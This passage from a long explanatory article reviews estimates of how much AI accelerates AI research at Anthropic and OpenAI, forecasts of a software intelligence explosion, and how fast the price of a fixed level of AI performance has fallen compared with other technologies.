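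Zvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, since the team settled on a factor of about 2 even though some ways of analysing the index gave much lower figures. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR considers it far from ideal that readers have to trust its judgement on this.

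METR lists reasons why the estimate might be too low or too high, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The true figure could be higher because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, because AI is taking over more research tasks, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. It could be lower because causes other than AI may have contributed, because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The last reason seems the most worrying. If Anthropic would have grown 30% faster in a typical period than it did then, a factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

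METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived.

### Anthropic's threshold

These measurements matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy ties stricter precautions to a doubling of the pace of its AI progress. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was still well short of such a doubling, which it described as a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress".

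Anthropic's earlier evidence on the subject had been thin. In February 2026 it argued in a Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but not because of the evidence Anthropic gave. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it.

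By August, Anthropic was much closer to the early-warning threshold. In its public Risk Report that month, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Brinsa writes, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the larger assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the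 threshold.

The published estimates then rose quickly. According to Zvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. Much of this rise may come from newer data and different methods, so the three numbers can't be treated as measurements of the pace at three dates.

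Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on whether the overall pace has to double or AI alone has to double it. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8, just short of doubling. That shortfall is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report together with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seems to have crossed the threshold already. Naam, writing later in November, describes Anthropic as saying that it will cross it soon. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

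OpenAI's threshold was much higher. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for different AI capabilities, defined a "Critical" level of self-improvement. A model would reach that level if it could work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it could produce an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. It would have to sustain this fivefold speed-up for several months. If OpenAI were moving at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, it would be at about Anthropic's threshold and far below its own.

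Kwa criticises Anthropic's threshold because it includes only acceleration from AI, not from growth in compute. Greenblatt suggests that the pace of research is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is how much more work researchers get done and C is the growth in compute. If compute grew eightfold, this would multiply the pace by 8^0.45, or about 2.5. AI assistance could then double the pace, making it about 5 times as fast overall, before Anthropic reached its threshold.

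### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only one part of research, so Kwa tried to estimate how much more research each person was doing.

In Kwa's simplest model, research output is Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β), where q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of other work (thinking, writing, talking to colleagues), and β is the share of time people spent coding before AI. He sets β at one half. If AI helps only with coding, q_o stays the same while q_n grows eightfold, and output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

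Kwa's result barely changed under different assumptions about how easily code and the other work can replace each other. Kwa varied these assumptions because more code might be worth little without more of the other work.

| How well code can replace other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
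| Moderately (the simple model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to write more of it. They would have written eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all day coding, and a modest speed-up would explain the increase. Kwa also considered the case in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which gives a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times.

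The weak point is the 8. AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa's rough central guess, based on an earlier METR experiment, is that it uses 1.83 times as many, which would reduce the gain to about 2. People may also write code they don't need because it has become easy or fun. For example, Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to visualise the dependencies between tasks in a project, which nobody would have written by hand. In the same METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, but they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now.

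Kwa's central estimate is that AI lets each researcher get about 2.5 times as much done, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Under Greenblatt's formula, with compute held fixed, this would speed up the company's research by 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7 times. To double the pace, researchers would have to get about 3.5 times as much done. Kwa wrote in July, before Anthropic had finished the latest model in METR's data, so his result is at least compatible with a speedup of about 2 times in October. His estimate also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

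### Polls and the share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic's staff give much larger numbers when asked about their own productivity. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a survey in March, the median answer had been 4 times.

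Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold gain would make Anthropic's research about 3.9 times as fast, which is more than the upper figure that METR said would not surprise it. This suggests that either people overestimate how much AI helps them or much of their extra output doesn't lead to better models, and both are likely. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten experiments in a week may produce nothing useful. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The doubling since Mythos 5 is perhaps more informative than the level, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would cancel out, but nobody knows whether the tendency is constant.

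Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. The share doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

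### OpenAI's own research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI published how often its AI had succeeded at internal tasks of various lengths in each month from January to July. In November it extended the series and changed the method. Naam estimates from these data that AI at OpenAI completes tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success. He raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Google's data give about 9 minutes. Naam's extrapolations of METR's time horizons using index scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

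Part of this gap may come from whose working speed is used to measure the tasks. METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist can be up to 10 times faster. If OpenAI's researchers judge tasks by their own speed, this could account for a factor of 10, leaving a factor of about 3 unexplained. Naam thinks the gaps are far too large for this to fully explain them.

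A constant gap, however large, wouldn't affect the doubling time. The slow growth Naam found between June and October matters more, because it would mean the gap is widening. If so, some of the acceleration on benchmarks isn't carrying over to the work that would produce better AI.

But four months is a short time to measure a trend, and the tasks may have changed during it. Researchers who get a better model will probably give it harder tasks. A 30-minute task in October could then be more difficult for AI than a 30-minute task in June, and the success rate would stay low even though the model had improved. METR avoids this problem by giving successive models the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real ones.

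Naam's findings and METR's could both be correct, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to messier ones. The two sets of findings also describe different companies. The natural test would be to track Claude's monthly success rate on real tasks inside Anthropic, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

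## Forecasts that years of AI research will fit into months

Some forecasters think years of progress could fit into months once AI systems can do AI research without people. That would be a much larger speedup than the rough doubling METR estimates at Anthropic.

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this remark and object that an explosion might not follow, because each further improvement may be harder to find.

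Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. By his estimate, a decade's progress would let developers get the same result with 100,000 times less computing power. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that if AI did all AI research, AI software might come to double in capacity every few days instead of every few months, even if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

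The claim gained more prominent supporters in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence preliminary but urges governments to prepare. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't fully independent support for their earlier argument.

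William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the broader claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already described a "compressed 21st century" in which biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. A century of technological progress in a decade and a decade of AI progress in a year are both tenfold speed-ups. But AI research could speed up tenfold while medicine speeds up much less, because software research happens almost entirely on computers and a new drug also needs cell cultures, factories and patients.

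### How research can speed itself up

Forethought explains the feedback with a toy example. A computer runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the AI's efficiency. After two months, the same computer can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, so progress slows down.

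The usual measure of this balance is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Efficiency is then proportional to R^r, where R is cumulative research. Doubling efficiency requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes only 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

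The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | First five doublings, in months | Time until software is 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

With r = 2, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 18 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 20.5 months. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* puts these limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. This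 leaves room for Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress but not for a century of AI progress.

The starting speed matters as well as r. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months today, and guesses that a huge AI workforce could cut this to a month or two before any feedback begins. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year. Aschenbrenner's factor of 100,000 requires about 17 doublings. If the first took a month, all 17 would take less than four months with r = 2, but 17 months with r = 1.

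Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power than today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such systems may need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though each would need less computing power as software improved.

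### What r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. Forethought collects several such estimates by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

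Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these, but the estimate for it has a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for kinds of progress that the studies miss, Forethought puts its best guess for AI software at 1 to 4. It lowers this to 0.5 to 2 if computing power stops growing, a range that includes both an explosion and a fizzle.

Chan and colleagues rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

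Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a forecast with the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ, where A is software quality, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort adds, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which matches the earlier formula when λ = 1. Averaging over the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace then takes five weeks.

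The λ value of 1.40 looks too high. It means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much, although Chan and colleagues note that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take about 32 months. The model would still produce an explosion, but people would have nearly twice as long to react.

The value of r is also in doubt. Estimates of it may be too high because they come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. They may also be too low, because most of them ignore improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting how many people publish papers, which goes wrong if the important ideas came from a neighbouring field that was growing at a different rate. They think the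 data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, which is little evidence of how the equations would perform for a workforce that doubles within months.

### Compute for experiments

Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model, so millions of AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments.

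Economists often describe this kind of limit with the formula Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where Y is the pace of research, L is research labour and C is computing power, all relative to today. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If labour then grows without limit while computing power stays at today's level, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace approaches a maximum of (½)^(1/ρ). This maximum is 32 times today's pace for ρ = −0.2, close to the figure of about 30 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, but only twice today's pace for ρ = −1.

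A thirtyfold speedup would fit a decade of research into four months, but a twofold speedup would be too small to cause anything like an explosion. The argument therefore depends on the value of ρ, and Epoch AI says in a post the article quotes that it knows of no good estimate.

Forethought replies that better algorithms let experiments run with less computing power. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. This reply holds only if experiments of that size are still informative. The same gain in efficiency would let companies train much larger models, so a laptop experiment would be as small relative to the largest models as it is today. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

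It is unclear whether small experiments can show which new methods will work at large scale. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is probably easier than discovering which new method will work there.

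Fixed hardware might also make good ideas run out sooner. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers try methods that had been useless at smaller scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at high computing power than at low. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case where capability equals min(A, T) × T, with A as algorithmic efficiency and T as training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more chips.

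### Training time, data and human judgement

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each new generation of AI had to wait for such a run, there could be at most four generations a year, however many AI researchers there were. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, but it couldn't approach infinity at a fixed date. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero, but that growth can be faster than exponential without this.

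Companies could shorten training by accepting a smaller improvement in each new model. Forethought suggests that if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. It could also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Training time therefore seems more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one, but Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much it would limit progress.

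Data could limit progress more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for the shortage in mathematics and programming. It also suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can run an experiment and measure the result, but it is less suited to biology, where the answer may have to come from a living organism.

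Tasks that only people can do would limit the pace in a different way. Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%. They would finish it ten times as fast, but adding more AI systems would not speed them up further. Fitting a decade of research into a year therefore requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

It is hard to say which tasks will remain. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely leave out the choice of research ideas. There are some signs that models are improving at this kind of choice too. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next with those of human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50%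 for models released in 2025. This gives some support to the view that research will be fully automated, but choosing the next step in a project is much easier than deciding which project is worth a year of work.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Acceleration in AI progress can become self-sustaining before AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster without more people, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to better algorithms.

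They put the response of algorithms to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, measured in ECI points. The product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point makes AI research more than about 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting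 stronger.

This conclusion is fragile. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it would raise the response of algorithms to research effort to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But if staff were only twice as productive, each point would have added just 4%, and the feedback would be too weak with either threshold. Two of the researchers, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

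The average since early 2025 may also hide a recent increase. In Anthropic's October polls, staff reported twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newest internal model was less than 5 ECI points better than Mythos 5, the reported gain grew by more than 15% per point. The polls are far too unreliable to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but a careful measurement of the same gain would be useful.

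A doubled pace is also not the same as self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without such feedback, for instance if something else makes researchers more productive. METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore weak evidence about what happens next.

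Even a real self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls by only about half, because the other process needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect short accelerations of this kind, since AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

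### What forecasters expected

In their 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) how likely the threefold speed-up described earlier was to happen before 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The groups then said what they would forecast if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Most of the disagreement about the speed-up was therefore about whether AI would reach that level, which later tests could show. The expert forecasters thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much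 more sceptical.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and an unprecedented rise or fall in the world's energy use. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI. The medians themselves are weak evidence, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

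Some later forecasts are bolder. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said it expected the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. Chan and colleagues write that by mid-2028 AI may automate research projects that take months, but they get this date by extending METR's recent trend in time horizons, so their forecast has all the problems of that measure.

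People might also decide to prevent an explosion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without people. Forethought raised a similar possibility in 2025. A steady exponential pace requires r to be exactly 1, which is very unlikely by chance, but governments could try to hold progress to that pace by slowing it whenever it started to accelerate.

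### Faster AI and slower everything else

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps. Companies, hospitals and governments change slowly, sometimes for good reasons such as safety, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to reorganise their buildings and working methods to suit it.

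The evidence so far mostly fits their view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it could rarely do before, but that software development will still face largely the same constraints.

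Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI may not greatly speed up other technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They worry that these delays would slow some harmful uses less than the defences against them. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

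Slow adoption is a strong objection to the forecast of a century of technology in a decade, but a weaker one to the forecast of a decade of AI research in a year, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Slow adoption elsewhere would affect these companies mainly by limiting their money for chips, which comes from revenue and from investors who expect more revenue later. Both sources could shrink sharply if customers took decades to find good uses for AI. Software would then have to improve with roughly the existing hardware, and Forethought's estimates of r are lowest for that situation.

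## The price of a fixed performance in AI and in other technologies

AI's progress so far can already be compared with that of older technologies, although nobody can yet test the forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The closest thing to a common unit for this comparison is money. The measure is the lowest price each year at which anyone could buy a fixed level of performance, such as one watt of solar power or a certain score on a science test. If that price falls from $10 to $1, the technology has become ten times better in this respect.

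This also avoids most of the problem of the vertical axis, because finding the cheapest model that gets at least half the questions right only requires knowing which models do.

The price of a fixed performance can't measure the arrival of new abilities, such as GPT-4's, which no amount of money would have bought in 2020. It also depends on factors other than engineering progress, such as competition and the cost of materials.

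### How fast most technologies get cheaper

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a rate that differs from one technology to another. Most of the chemicals and energy technologies in such datasets became a few percent to about 10% cheaper per year. Computer hardware and genome sequencing became cheaper much faster.

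These datasets cover only products whose costs somebody recorded over many years, and people may be more likely to keep records of things that improve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to cover almost everything else. It sorts US patents into 1,757 fields and estimates each field's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the patent citation network. Most fields improve by less than 25% a year. The slowest, at 1.9%, is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, and the fastest, at 228.8%, is a kind of network software.

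The top figure means a factor of 3.3 per year if the rate compounds annually, or almost 10 if the rate is continuous, as is common in this field. Both factors are probably too high, because the rates are estimated from patents rather than measured from performance, and the highest of 1,757 noisy estimates will usually have a large upward error. The claim that most technologies improve slowly is much safer, because it doesn't depend on the estimate for any single technology.

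### Moore's law, Wright's law and solar panels

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright showed that the cost of building a given aeroplane design fell as a power of the number already built, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts. Wright's law is

p = a·x^(−b),

where p is the price, x is the total number ever produced, a is the price of the first unit and b measures how strongly experience lowers the price. Each doubling of x multiplies the price by 2^(−b), so b = 0.32 means that the price falls by 20% per doubling. Moore's law, in its general form, leaves out production:

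p = p₀·e^(−mt),

where p₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and m is the rate of decline.

The two laws make the same prediction if production grows exponentially. If x grows in proportion to e^(gt), Wright's law gives a price that falls in proportion to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with m = bg. If production growth then slows, the price falls more slowly under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's.

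Past data do not clearly show which law is right. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested both on 62 technologies, and *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecasts best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too high a price, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

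The price of solar panels has fallen fairly steadily for decades. Our World in Data puts the price of solar modules, after inflation, at $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019. The price fell 279-fold in 43 years, or by a factor of 1.14 per year, halving about every five years. Total installed capacity doubled about 21 times over the same period, so the price fell by a little over 20% per doubling.

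The long decline, which has not ended so far, has had several causes, including larger factories, cheaper silicon, more efficient cells and government subsidies that created demand. Prices stalled in the mid-2000s, when purified silicon was scarce, and then fell by at least three-quarters between 2008 and 2013 as Chinese factories expanded. Even in those five years, the fastest stretch, prices fell by a factor of only about 1.3 per year.

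### What has happened to AI prices

In 2024 the investment firm a16z, which backs AI companies, popularised the claim that AI gets ten times cheaper every year. When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that scored 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, got the same score for $0.06. The price of this fairly modest performance fell 1,000-fold in three years, more than the price of solar modules fell in 43 years.

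Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks. For each score that had once been a record, it found the cheapest model at each date that scored at least as high, and fitted an exponential decline to those models' prices. The price of GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold per year. Across all benchmarks and scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold.

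The highest of these factors come from very short periods. Matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond cost $6 per million tokens in June 2024 and $0.18 in February 2025. Epoch AI's fitted curve gives a factor of 400 per year for this example, but the price itself fell 33-fold, in less than eight months.

The price per token can also mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they need for a task. Reasoning models use so many that they can be cheap per token and expensive per question. Epoch AI left them out for this reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by multiplying each token price by the number of tokens a model used on the whole benchmark. They then fitted the equation

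log(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t,

where logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)) and β₂ shows how the price of a given score changes over time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025.

The table shows how many times cheaper the same score became per year, with 90% intervals in brackets. A value below 1 means the price rose. "Best-value" models are those that no earlier model beat on both score and price. Open models are ones anyone can download and run.

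| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | – | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the price declines in the first column as a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The programming result rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with no decline. The rate also depends heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of scores and by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest.

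More recent estimates by Epoch AI are close to this range. Its September 2026 article "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" put the fall in price at a factor of 13 per year. Epoch AI also calculated that the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath fell about threefold between April and December 2025, which is equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year. The savings came from using fewer tokens, as output fell from 43 million tokens to 5 million while each token became more expensive.

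### A much slower price index

Zhu (2026) measured a far slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*. Official statisticians often follow the price of each product for as long as it is on sale, and by this method AI prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But AI companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They instead release a better one at a similar price, which this method does not count as a fall in price.

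To include such improvements, Zhu estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and fitted the equation

log(price) = α + β·capability + δ_t,

where δ_t shows how prices in month t differ from other months for models of equal capability. By this measure, the price per token fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average listed price actually rose slightly, so the whole decline comes from better models.

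This is much less than a factor of 5 or 10, partly because Zhu's index covers all the benchmarked models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest way to reach a score. But even the lowest price per token fell by just 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% among those above the 75th percentile. A more important reason may be that Zhu's main index measures the price per token. On FrontierMath, all of the savings came from using fewer tokens, which an index of token prices can't measure.

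The price per completed task would settle the question, but Zhu's data can't show whether it fell. One version of the index rises and another falls, and both intervals include zero. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the decline per task reported in an earlier version of the paper. The data also can't contradict Epoch AI's factor of 13, because they include only 14 of the 87 models in its series of the cheapest ways to reach each performance level.

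Zhu's index also has the vertical-axis problem, because it depends on how far apart models are on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks used to link models on that scale showed signs that developers might have trained models on the questions. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models but, in one version of the analysis, cut the estimated price decline from 59% to 32% a year. Studies that look for the cheapest model above a certain score don't need these distances, but leaked questions can still distort their results, because a small model trained on the answers will seem to match a large one at a fraction of the price.

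### How much better algorithms contribute

Progress in algorithms is measurable without prices, as the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it from the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

C = k·ln(F) + b,

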